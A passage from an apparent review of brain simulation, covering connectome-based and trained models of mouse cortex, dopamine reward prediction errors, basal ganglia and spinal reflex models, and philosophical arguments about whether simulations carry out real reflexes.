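The newest version takes its connection statistics from electron microscopy. Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, built ten networks, each with about 67,000 neurons and 24 million connections. The connections are still drawn at random, so none corresponds to a particular connection in a mouse. The group then trained the networks to match recordings from living mice. In each training step, a network received half a second of grey screen and half a second of moving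 stripes as input. The program compared the network's activity with the recordings for each cell type, then adjusted the strengths of connections within V1 and of background input. Training could not add or remove connections, or turn excitation into inhibition. It also kept the spread of strengths between each pair of cell types close to measured values.

The table gives the median similarity between the networks and the mice, where a higher score is a closer match:

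| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates, grey screen | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Firing rates, moving stripes | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Preference for particular orientations | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Responses to natural images | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Selectivity for particular natural images | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Before training, the network built from measured statistics was stable and showed some orientation preference, but its firing rates were far too low. Tracing the feeding circuit in the fly brain model required tuning one number, whereas matching firing rates in this model required training millions of connections. Natural images are the more convincing test, because the networks had been trained only on stripes and grey screens.

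One prediction also suggests that the connection statistics affect the model's responses beyond the effect of training. Near-projecting neurons, a type of layer 5 cell, responded less reliably to images in the model than the layer's other excitatory cells, although all had the same training targets. Ito and colleagues then found the same difference in recordings from a mouse. This may be because near-projecting cells receive far fewer inputs than their neighbours, as microscopy shows.

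When the group removed the constraints on connection strengths, a trained network could still reproduce the mice's activity, but this disrupted the patterns linking a connection's strength to the tuning of its two cells. A match in activity therefore establishes little about a network's connections, since activity alone could not distinguish this network from the constrained one.

### A whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer

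In November 2025, Japanese and American researchers announced a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The simulation has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and the computer needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) calls its simulation a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex". The word "copy" is misleading. The data came from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. The connection database pools data from many mice and records how strongly one region projects to another, but not which neuron connects to which, so the individual connections must have been generated by rules.

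The achievement was in computing, and the researchers presented it at a supercomputing conference. The university's release reports the model's size but doesn't mention fitting the model to recordings from a mouse or comparing it with them. The Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* shows the cortex in a resting state. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that the work showed such simulations were technically feasible, which did not make the model complete or accurate. He said that it lacked plasticity, neuromodulators and very detailed sensory input. The release suggests using the model to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks, but its predictions would mean little until someone had checked its normal activity.

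Size alone was not new either. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists simulations that used simpler neurons. The oldest it lists is a mouse-scale network of 8 million neurons, and another, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses, took about 41 minutes to simulate one second. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. They derived its wiring from magnetic resonance images, which are far too coarse to show individual neurons.

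CerebroSim can save memory by recomputing synapses when it needs them instead of storing them, because it generates them by a repeatable procedure rather than copying them from a particular brain. This method would not work for a measured connectome, whose details do not follow from a formula. Synapses that learn would also need memory to store their changes.

### A measured cubic millimetre

The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, measured wiring in mouse cortex. The researchers first showed videos to one mouse and recorded about 75,000 excitatory neurons in its visual areas. They then mapped the same tissue, roughly a cubic millimetre, with an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. People had proofread only a subset of the neurons, so the map is much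 less finished than the fly's.

The project's best-known model does not use this map. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained an artificial neural network to predict each recorded neuron's response to a video from the video itself and the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. Its main component, the core, was trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight other mice. The group then froze the core and fitted the remaining parts to the MICrONS mouse, using about 42 minutes of data per recording session.

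Wang and colleagues measured accuracy as

CCnorm = CC / CCmax

where CC is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses, and CCmax is the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach, given that a neuron responds a little differently each time. For videos the network had not seen, the median neuron scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the session. Squaring these scores suggests that the network accounted for very roughly a third to three fifths of the predictable variation. In other mice, it also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial stimuli although it had trained only on natural videos.

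Researchers call such a network a "digital twin", which is useful because they can show it any number of videos after the mouse is dead. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports a test of this use in three other mice. The images that best excited a neuron were much the same whether researchers derived them from the living mouse's responses or from its twin's. With the twin of the MICrONS mouse, researchers can compare what neurons respond to with how they connect. *Foundation model of neural activity* reports that this twin helped predict neurons' types and connections.

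In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, though, the twin is a simulation, not an emulation. It matches the neurons' output without using their connections, so it cannot predict the effect of cutting a particular synapse. The wiring was also measured, but the wiring map and the model fitted to the activity are separate. Ito and colleagues' model comes closer to combining wiring and activity by using the map's statistics, though not the map itself.

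### Why the cortex is harder than the fly

Biologists can find the motor neuron MN9 in any fly, so they could test predictions from one fly's map in other flies. Two mice have the same types of cortical neuron in similar layers, but most cells in one have no exact counterpart in the other. Blue Brain did make versions of its circuit for five rats. *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* explains that these versions used each animal's layer heights and cell densities. The same algorithm generated the connections in all five, so any other differences between the rats' wiring were lost.

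Learning accounts for some of those differences. In the fly's mushroom body, modellers know which synapses change and roughly how, so they can start with measured wiring and add a learning rule. In the cortex, experience alters connections throughout the tissue, and a network whose connections are sampled from statistics lacks those changes. Training the network on recordings may give it the right activity, but the optimiser's changes to its connections need not resemble those that learning made in the mouse.

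Simulations of cortex also have to estimate input that comes from outside the mapped tissue. The fly's feeding circuit lies within the mapped brain from taste neuron to motor neuron, whereas almost any path through a cubic millimetre of cortex begins and ends outside it. Ito and colleagues used 43 reconstructed axons from the thalamus, which relays visual signals to the cortex, to estimate how the 17,400 input cells in their model should connect.

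A whole-brain map would show those paths, the dopamine neurons and most of the circuits that control movement, but not the neurons' activity. Researchers can record about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons at once. Schons therefore expects the first mammalian emulations to combine data from many animals and to represent no individual. Researchers could compare such an emulation with mice in general, but they could not test it on anything one particular mouse had learned.

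## Models of mammalian reward and spinal reflexes

Modellers have separately simulated the midbrain's dopamine neurons, the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help select actions) and the spinal cord's reflex circuits, all of which are missing from the cortical simulations. They had no complete wiring diagram for any of these, so they used recordings from neurons, the known connections between cell types and, for reward, a theory of learning from psychology and computer science.

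### Reward prediction errors

According to this theory, animals learn when something surprises them. If a rat knows that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food. In the 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed an algorithm called temporal difference learning, which calculates the surprise at each moment:

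δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the animal's situation at one moment, s′ is its situation at the next, and r is any reward it receives in between. V is the future reward the animal predicts from a situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. The algorithm then adds αδ to V(s), where α is the learning rate, so the next prediction is more accurate.

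Suppose that a light comes on, a pause follows, and a monkey then gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every prediction start at zero. The prediction before the light stays at zero, because the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on. The table gives δ at each moment:

| Moment | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | After learning | After learning, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
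| Light comes on | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Pause begins | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Juice is due | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice is not predicted at all, so δ is 1 and the prediction during the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the start of the pause produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the juice produces an error of 0.5. Over many trials, the error gradually moves back to the light, and the predictions reach 0.9 at the light and 1 during the pause. The light then produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the juice produces none. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is 0 − 1 = −1.

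Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that dopamine neurons signal errors in reward prediction. In recordings from monkeys, 55 to 80% of midbrain dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the animal touched a piece of apple or received a drop of juice. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a light came on to get juice. At first, most of the neurons fired just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate just when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light.

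The equation matches the recordings strikingly well, but it requires a way to track time. In their simulation, Schultz and colleagues gave each cue a separate adjustable weight for every time step after it appeared, and they acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain tracks such intervals. In the recordings, the neurons' firing dipped at the usual time when the juice came half a second late, but not when it came half a second early. A prediction based only on the time since the light would produce a dip in both cases, so the early juice must somehow have cancelled the prediction.

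### Support and challenges since 1997

Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when a fully predicted reward arrived. The rats then learned about a cue that they would otherwise have failed to learn about because of blocking. Researchers have also found signals resembling prediction errors in several species, recently including healthy people. *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning* (Sands, Batten and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of dopamine inside volunteers' noses, where its peaks moved from the reward to the cue, as the theory predicts.

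Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the circuit that does the subtraction. In untrained mice, they used light to activate neurons with the D1 type of dopamine receptor in part of the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. In trained mice, the activity of such neurons resembles V. The dopamine neurons fired more when the stimulation began and less when it ended, as if they were computing the change in V. During steady stimulation they fired slightly below their normal rate. The equation predicts this too, because with constant V and no reward, δ = γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is less than 1. The team estimated γ from these responses at 0.53 per second, so a reward one second later would count for about half as much. Another group's estimate was about 0.9.

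If the subtraction is built into the wiring, a good enough connectome might reproduce it without training. But the D1 neurons are inhibitory, so they probably excite dopamine neurons indirectly, by silencing other neurons that inhibit them. A model in which every neuron starts out silent, like the fly brain model of Shiu and colleagues, would fail because those other neurons would have no activity to suppress. That model failed with the feeding neuron Phantom for the same reason.

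Other results are harder to reconcile with the equation. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a tone predicted sugar water. The mice needed an average of 94 trials to learn with a minute between trials, and about 9 with ten minutes between them, so both groups took roughly an hour and a half. With the longer gap, the dopamine response to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials. A modeller could make α proportional to the time between rewards, but the theory gives no reason to do so. Burke and colleagues prefer a model in which each reward triggers learning about the cues that came before it.

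Some dopamine neurons seem to signal prediction errors unrelated to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain rose when the mice moved towards the other side. The rise shrank as they learned which movement went with which sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. The size of the reward did not affect it. Stimulating dopamine release there made mice more likely to repeat the movement they had just made, so this signal may help to form habits. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting neutral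 cues, before the rats had any reason to care about them.

Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to either greatly improve the temporal difference framework or abandon it. Its equation still describes many dopamine neurons well, especially those that project to the nucleus accumbens in the lower part of the striatum. But mammals evidently have several teaching signals, so a model with only the temporal difference signal is incomplete, even as a model of learning.

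### A spiking model of the basal ganglia

The equation does not specify any neurons. *How cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic subnetworks can shift decision policies to increase reward rate* (Bahuguna, Verstynen and Rubin, 2025) uses the theory in a network of spiking neurons. The network includes populations for the cortex, striatum, globus pallidus, subthalamic nucleus and thalamus. The output neurons of the basal ganglia normally inhibit the thalamus. When the cortex excites the striatum's "direct pathway", the pathway inhibits these output neurons, so the thalamus can trigger an action. The "indirect pathway" has the opposite effect. Most populations have two copies, one for each action the model can choose, and the copies compete.

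The task was to choose between two options, one that always gave a reward and one that never did. After each choice, the program set the size of the dopamine response from the prediction error, and dopamine changed the synapses from cortex to striatum. In a closely related model, a positive dopamine signal strengthens active synapses onto the direct pathway and weakens those onto the indirect pathway (Yu, Rubin and Verstynen, 2026, *Learning reweights the decision dynamics of cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic pathways*). The rewarded action then becomes easier to trigger.

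Bahuguna and colleagues built 300 versions of the network. They used a genetic algorithm, which varies candidate settings and keeps the better ones, to search for settings that met three conditions: every cell type had to fire at rates seen in animals, the basal ganglia had to control the thalamus, and the networks had to differ in how fast they responded. The search fitted the networks' activity before learning and did not select for success at the task. The networks began at chance and chose correctly about 90% of the time after 15 trials.

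An ideal player would repeat a rewarded choice, switch after an unrewarded one, and make at most one mistake. The networks did worse because every population received noisy background input. Learning made them faster and more accurate, and together these changes increased the reward rate almost as quickly as possible. This comparison is with a mathematical optimum, not with the choices of a living animal. The prediction error and its effect on synapses were also built into the model, so its success shows that the theory can work in a network with realistic firing rates, but not that mammals learn this way.

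That model has no dopamine neurons. *Functional Relevance of Different Basal Ganglia Pathways Investigated in a Spiking Model* (Berthet, Lindahl and colleagues, 2016) describes a smaller one that does, a network of 725 neurons that had to learn which of three actions was correct in each of three situations. The correct answers changed every 40 trials. A correct choice increased the excitation of the dopamine neurons, while part of the striatum inhibited them in proportion to the expected reward. The dopamine neurons thus subtracted the expected reward from the actual reward. They did not use the predicted value of the next situation, so the model computes a simpler error than the one in the equation above.

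Berthet and colleagues also disabled parts of the simulated circuit. It performed worse without the indirect pathway than without the direct one. They silenced 16, 33 or 66% of the dopamine neurons to imitate Parkinson's disease, in which such neurons die. Based on the results, they suggested that researchers may have overlooked damage to the direct pathway. But the program supplied several steps that a brain would have to perform. It counted spikes to choose the action, checked whether the choice was correct, and after a fixed delay delivered a reward that consisted only of a higher rate of input to the dopamine neurons.

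### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine caused pleasure. Kent Berridge, who shared this view, recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues had to give it up after experiments in which they measured rats' facial reactions to sweet tastes.

An animal may eat more because the food tastes better or because it is more motivated to get it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that the experimenter avoids this ambiguity by putting the solution directly into the rat's mouth, so the rat does not have to approach the food or choose to eat it. Destroying dopamine fibres with a toxin, or blocking dopamine receptors, changed how much rats ate but did not seem to change their facial expressions.

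Raising dopamine increases motivation. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* describes rats with high dopamine that ran more eagerly towards sweet food, ate more of it and worked harder for it, but showed no reliable change in "liking". Animals with too many D2 dopamine receptors were less willing to work for a reward but still reacted normally to its taste.

An experiment on mice that could not make dopamine also separates wanting from learning. According to *Dopamine in the Brain*, researchers gave the mice caffeine, which made them active enough to explore a T-shaped maze with food in it. In the next test, the researchers restored the mice's dopamine with the drug L-dopa and found that the mice had learned where the food was. So mice can learn about a reward without dopamine, though apparently they do not pursue it unless dopamine or something else gets them moving. This is compatible with the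 prediction error theory, because dopamine may still drive learning in normal animals, but it means that other mechanisms can drive learning too.

Edmund Rolls disputes this split in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He argues that genes or learning mark certain things as goals, and that this makes an animal both work for a goal and have an emotion when it gets it. He says "wanting" in Berridge's sense describes a conditioned approach to rewards rather than motivation in general. The dispute is partly about words, but the experiments show that a change in dopamine can alter how hard a rat works without altering its response to the taste.

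The basal ganglia models contain neither wanting nor liking in these senses. In Bahuguna and colleagues' model, dopamine changes synapses after a choice. When the group switched this learning off for testing, the networks kept making the choices they had learned. By contrast, blocking dopamine in a living animal makes it less willing to work even for a familiar reward. The simulated task requires no effort, and the network has no hunger that could change the reward's value from day to day.

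Multiplying r by a number that falls as the animal eats would not fully model hunger, because it would not update the predictions the animal has already learned. Suppose a simulated rat learned while hungry that a light predicts food worth 1. After a large meal, r falls to zero, but the stored prediction stays at 1 until several trials bring less reward than predicted. In living rats, dopamine responses to a food fall as soon as the food loses its value, according to Dudhabhate and Costa. Schultz and colleagues described a related problem in 1997. Their signal is a single number that does not specify the kind of reward, so an animal relying on it alone might learn to approach food when thirsty.

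These models are even further from reproducing liking. The programmer sets the value of the juice, which enters the equation as the number r. The models have no taste neurons to detect sugar and no circuit to produce the facial reaction to a sweet taste. A modeller could add both without changing the prediction error.

### The stretch reflex

Spinal reflexes are easier to model, because their pathways are short and physiologists have studied them for more than a century. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the muscle at the front of the thigh stretches. Sensors inside the muscle, called muscle spindles, detect the stretch. Each has a fast sensory fibre that runs to the spinal cord and directly excites motor neurons of the same muscle. The muscle contracts and the leg kicks. The fibre also excites inhibitory neurons that relax the opposing muscle at the back of the thigh.

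In its simplest form, a model of the reflex needs one equation:

a(t) = a0 + G × (L(t − τ) − L0)

The muscle's activation a is its background level a0 plus a correction that depends on how far the muscle's length L exceeds a reference length L0. G is the strength of the reflex, and τ is the time the signal takes to travel to the spinal cord and back. If G is 5% per millimetre, a stretch of 4 mm raises the activation by 20 percentage points after a delay of τ. If G or τ is too large, each correction arrives too late and overshoots, and the limb shakes. The nervous system can also change G by adjusting the sensitivity of the spindles.

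This equation imitates the reflex without representing any neurons. More detailed models add neurons, muscles and a skeleton. Recent examples listed by Wang-Chen and Ramdya include biophysical models of the sensors that measure body position, a simulation of human walking that uses feedback loops, and a model of how spasticity progresses, a condition in which stretch reflexes are too strong. They also list a mouse body with muscles and a rat body that imitates recorded movements. These bodies present the same difficulty as the fly's, because a trained controller can produce lifelike movement without the animal's circuits.

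In 2005, Örjan Ekeberg and Keir Pearson simulated a cat's hind legs to test which reflex signals make a leg leave the ground during walking. Experiments on walking cats had suggested two signals, a drop in the load on the ankle muscles and extension of the hip. The simulated legs stepped stably when the load signal was used, with or without the hip signal, but not when the hip signal was used alone. The two legs alternated without any direct link between their controllers, because each leg's movement changed the load on the other. The controllers used rules based on cat physiology rather than simulated spinal neurons.

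In 2016, Eduardo Martin Moraud and colleagues used simulated neurons to model the muscle spindle circuits in a rat's spinal cord and study how electrical stimulation of the cord helps injured rats to walk. A model of the hind limb converted the rat's movements into muscle lengths, which set the firing of the simulated sensory fibres. The simulations suggested that stimulation acts through the spindle circuits and that adjusting it during each step could correct the gait. When the group tried this in rats with spinal cord injuries, it improved walking and balance. This is better evidence for the model than a realistic-looking gait would be, because the model predicted the effect of an intervention. But it tests how the main groups of neurons interact, not whether each simulated neuron is connected to the right neurons.

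### Joining these models to a connectome

No large, biologically detailed simulation of a mammalian brain appears to include a working dopamine system. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still mostly omit neuromodulation. The closest exception among large models is Eliasmith's Spaun, which has basal ganglia and uses a dopamine-like error signal to learn which of three options gives the most reward. Its designers calculated its connections from the functions they wanted it to perform, so its wiring is no closer to a connectome than that of the smaller models.

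To replace those designed connections with measured ones, researchers would need a map that includes the striatum, the midbrain and the paths that carry taste and hunger signals to them. Dopamine affects striatal neurons with D1 receptors differently from those with D2 receptors, so the map would have to distinguish the two. Standard electron microscopy does not show receptor types, but expansion microscopy might, because it preserves molecular labels. The model would also need steady background firing. In Berthet and colleagues' network, the output neurons of the basal ganglia fire about 35 times a second without any input from the striatum, and the less the output neurons for an action fire, the more likely the program is to select that action. Modellers would have to take the learning rule from experiments, as they did for the fly, because the connectome would not supply it.

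A modeller could test such a model before it learns anything by repeating Campbell and colleagues' experiment in simulation. This would involve activating the simulated D1 neurons in the same patterns and checking whether the dopamine neurons fire at the start, pause at the end and stay slightly below their normal rate in between. If they did so with the measured wiring but not with rewired controls, the circuit would be computing part of the prediction error without the equation being programmed in. For the stretch reflex, a modeller could bend a simulated joint, as Muñoz Arias did with the fly's leg, and see whether an untrained model built from a map of the spinal cord resists.

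## Whether a simulated circuit carries out the same kind of process

When someone bends a joint of Muñoz Arias's simulated fly, the leg resists. One observer may call this a reflex, and another may say that a computer has merely calculated what a reflex would do. They may agree on every fact about the simulation and disagree only about what makes two processes the same kind.

People commonly use one of three standards to judge whether a model has a fly's feeding reflex. The behavioural standard requires the model to extend its proboscis whenever a fly would. The functional standard also requires something inside the model to have the same causes and effects as in a fly, including its relations to other internal states. For example, hunger should strengthen the response and a bitter taste should suppress it. One line of code could replace a hundred neurons under this standard if it had the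 same causal role. Functionalists apply this standard to minds, because they define a mental state by its causal role and not by the material that plays it. The mechanistic standard requires parts of the model to correspond to parts of the fly, and both to respond in the same way to interventions such as silencing the same relay neuron in each.

A model can meet the demanding standard of matching an animal's mechanism and still fail the easier one of matching its behaviour. Shiu and colleagues' brain model does well on mechanism but produces no behaviour because it has no body. Eon's simulated fly walks and feeds, but the controllers that move its legs have no counterpart in a real fly's nerve cord.

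### Why behaviour is not enough

The best-known argument against judging by behaviour alone concerns intelligence. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. People can type only finitely many conversations in that time, so a large team of programmers could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. They might choose each reply by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with it and types the next line. After each new sentence, it does the same with the whole conversation so far.

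Block's argument only requires this machine to be possible in principle. Nobody could build it, because even if the judge chose from only 1,000 sentences at each of 60 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10^180 conversations. The machine would talk as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply. He extends the argument to robots, whose digital senses can deliver only finitely many patterns in a given time. A simulated fly already has such senses, so in principle a lookup table could replace its whole nervous system without changing its behaviour.

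Block thinks Martians who behaved like us could be intelligent even if they processed information quite differently. But he doesn't count behaviour as intelligent if it merely echoes someone else's intelligence, as when a chess player faces two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other.

Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, a good enough behavioural test would show this without anyone looking inside the machine. More behavioural tests would help with today's simulated flies, since a script that covers only sugar and dust will fail when the food tastes bitter. But no simulated fly has a wide enough range of behaviour for such tests to rule out every wrong mechanism.

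Block's argument applies only partly to reflexes. A conversation produced from a lookup table is disappointing because it seemed to involve thought, but nobody supposes that a knee jerk does. If a mechanical leg kicked when tapped, people could fairly call that a reflex in the everyday sense, but not in the biologist's sense, because the leg has no neurons.

The idea of an echo is still useful, because the fly that found odour sources was mostly echoing a steering rule that Minnick and colleagues had written, and the gait of Eon's fly echoes the recorded steps of living flies. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* notes that such training can be defended as a stand-in for the tuning that an animal's nervous system undergoes as it develops. Block would have some sympathy with this defence, because he grants that a machine that learns and solves problems has intelligence of its own. But even if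 the trained skill belongs to the simulated fly, the fly may have acquired it in a way that no living fly does.

### Matching a model to a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a mathematical model explains something about the brain, rather than just redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the real mechanism. The model's variables must correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and the mathematical relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

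One of their examples is a formula for how a visual neuron responds to a spot of light at a distance x from the centre of the area it watches:

R(x) = A × e^(−x²/a²) − B × e^(−x²/b²)

With b larger than a, light near the centre excites the neuron and light further out inhibits it. The formula fits recordings well, but none of its terms stands for a cell or a synapse. It would begin to explain the response if someone identified which cells supply the excitation and which the inhibition. The "digital twin" of the MICrONS mouse predicts much more accurately but has the same limitation.

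Each unit in the fly brain model, by contrast, stands for a particular neuron, and each weight for a measured connection. Experiments must determine whether the causal relations also match. According to *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, a mechanistic model should specify how the mechanism behaves under normal conditions, abnormal inputs, and internal disruptions. Shiu and colleagues met this requirement by silencing the same cell types in the model and in living flies.

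Intervening only in the model gives much weaker evidence. In simulations of the MaleCNS map, Muñoz Arias found that input from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation, alone could drive the motor neurons of the muscles that power flight. Removing three excitatory relay neurons lowered the firing of one group of these motor neurons by 31%, and removing an inhibitory relay raised it by 37%. This shows how the signal travels through the model. Nobody yet knows whether a living fly uses the same path, so the result is still a prediction about the mechanism.

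How much of a real circuit's detail must a simulation match? According to Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Kaplan and Craver hold that a model explains more as it includes more relevant details. Ross argues against this because some models explain why physically different neurons behave alike, which they can do only by leaving out the details in which the neurons differ.

The same reviewer of *The digital sphinx* points to Eve Marder's work on how much the properties of neurons and synapses vary between nervous systems. Marder's group found that circuits with quite different properties can produce nearly the same rhythm. If circuits needed identical properties to share a mechanism, two flies could hardly share a feeding reflex. It seems fairer to ask whether the model differs from a fly, in ways that affect the reflex, more than flies differ from one another. For feeding, the relevant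 parts are probably cell types, since the response persisted when Muñoz Arias swapped partners within each type.

### How the worm, fly and mammal models compare

The table applies these tests to the main cases. "In the model only" means that researchers changed the simulation but did not make the same change in an animal.

| Model | Wiring | Engineered stand-ins | Rewired control | Intervention tests | Learning | Internal needs |
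|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm: OpenWorm | measured | borrowed or hand-set neuron properties | none known | none known | no | no |
| Worm: BAAIWorm | measured | fitted connection strengths | deletions only | in the model only | no | no |
| Fly: Shiu and colleagues' feeding and grooming | measured | chosen sensory firing rates | passed for feeding | mostly passed in living flies | no | no |
| Fly: Eon Systems' embodied model | measured, brain only | hand-set links, trained leg controllers | none known | none of its own | no | no |
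| Fly body, worm wiring: *The digital sphinx* | measured, wrong animal | trained decoder | not run | none | in training only | no |
| Fly: Muñoz Arias's leg reflex | measured | sensors and actuators | passed in most versions | in the model only | no | no |
| Fly: Pugliese and colleagues' walking rhythm | measured | assumed neuron properties | passed at some levels | two passed in headless flies, main one untested | no | no |
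| Fly: Minnick and colleagues' odour navigation | measured | hand-written steering rule | failed once the valence was fixed | in the model only | in separate tests | no |
| Fly: Asis's odour learning | measured, with edits | learning rule, punishment signal | not run | in the model only | yes | no |
| Rat: Blue Brain cortex | inferred | noise for missing input | two wiring rules compared | some experiments recreated | not in these tests | no |
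| Mouse: Allen Institute visual cortex | inferred | trained connection strengths | none known | none known | in training only | no |
| Mammal: basal ganglia networks | inferred | reward and choice | none known | in the model only | yes | no |
| Rat: muscle spindle circuits | inferred | recorded leg movements | none known | passed in injured rats | no | no |

The feeding and grooming circuits in the fly brain model come closest to meeting the mechanism standard, at the level of which neurons excite or inhibit which. They meet the functional role standard less fully because nothing in the model can make the fly hungry. The leg reflex and the walking rhythm have plausible mechanisms, but biologists have yet to run the key tests in living flies. The spindle model meets the mechanism standard at the coarser level of groups of neurons.

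In Asis's fly and the basal ganglia networks, dopamine plays part of the role of a teaching signal. It changes the right synapses and so changes later choices, but the modeller decides what triggers it.

Eon's walking, the sphinx and the odour-finding fly meet only the standard of behaviour. BAAIWorm's approach to food probably also meets only that standard, because its fitted connections may carry signals by the wrong routes. OpenWorm and the cortical models do not connect sensing to movement, so they have no reflex by any standard. Some of the cortical models reproduce the activity of cortical tissue, but whether they do so by the same mechanism requires a separate test.

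### Storms, routes and reflexes

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He made the same point about simulating lactation, which no one expects to produce milk, and photosynthesis, which no one expects to produce sugar. He thought a nonliving artefact might have a mind if it reproduced the brain's causal powers, but that running a program does not reproduce them.

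Searle applied this to brain simulations. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers in Chinese, but Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the pipes copy the pattern of the neurons' firing but leave out whatever property of neurons produces understanding.

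Daniel Dennett replied that Searle had misidentified the brain's product. Dennett argued that a brain produces control of a body, rather than a substance like milk, and that a computer can produce real control too. He thought Searle's claim was harder to defend than the claim that no digital computer could control behaviour as swiftly and intelligently as a brain does. The latter claim is partly about speed. Shiu and colleagues' program ran about 300 times too slowly to control a real proboscis, but faster hardware could close such a gap.

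*Conscious Entities* (2014), a blog on the philosophy of mind, similarly distinguishes physical from abstract products. The route a computer works out for a simulated flight to Paris is a real route, even though the simulation takes nobody there. Reichert, in *Simulated rainstorms don't make for an argument*, accepts that the storm comparison clarifies what a simulation is but denies that it proves anything by itself. One still has to show whether the process is more like the rain, which is physical, or the route, which is abstract.

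When a simulated fly eats, no sugar enters a gut and no cell gains energy, so feeding in the metabolic sense does not happen. The simulation may still carry out the reflex that starts the meal. If that reflex consists in turning activity in the sugar neurons into activity in MN9, unless bitter neurons interfere, then a computer that works out this transformation carries out the reflex, much as a calculator really adds.

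Searle also answered this, pointing out that a stomach turns inputs into outputs too, and someone could describe digestion as information processing. On this view, the numbers in a computer stand for spikes only because people read them that way. This is a reasonable worry about a program that only fills a file with numbers.

The objection has much less force once the program drives a machine. If engineers connected a sugar sensor to the model's taste neurons and a motor to MN9, sugar would make a real part move, whether or not anyone interpreted the numbers in between. Even the water pipes could do this, if sugar opened the first valve and the last pipe pushed a lever. Searle argued that adding sensors and motors would add no understanding, and that people who appeal to a robot have conceded that the program alone is not enough. Someone who thinks the machine has a reflex can accept both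 points, because a reflex needs causes and effects in the world but no understanding.

Such a machine is not far off. Muñoz Arias's leg reflex still worked when a simulated electric motor replaced the muscle at every joint, and the small walking machine that runs on a fly connectome already takes its visual input from a webcam. If engineers connected its Giant Fiber to its legs, an object rushing at the camera could make it jump. The jump would have the functional role of an escape reflex. How well it met the standard of mechanism would depend on the path to the Giant Fiber, and ordinary image-processing software now replaces the first stages of that path.

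### Reward and bodily need

Reward is a harder case because one part of it, the teaching signal, looks like a computation, while another part may not be one. In the temporal difference equation, the prediction error is a number that changes other numbers, and a computer running the equation really does the subtraction that produces it.

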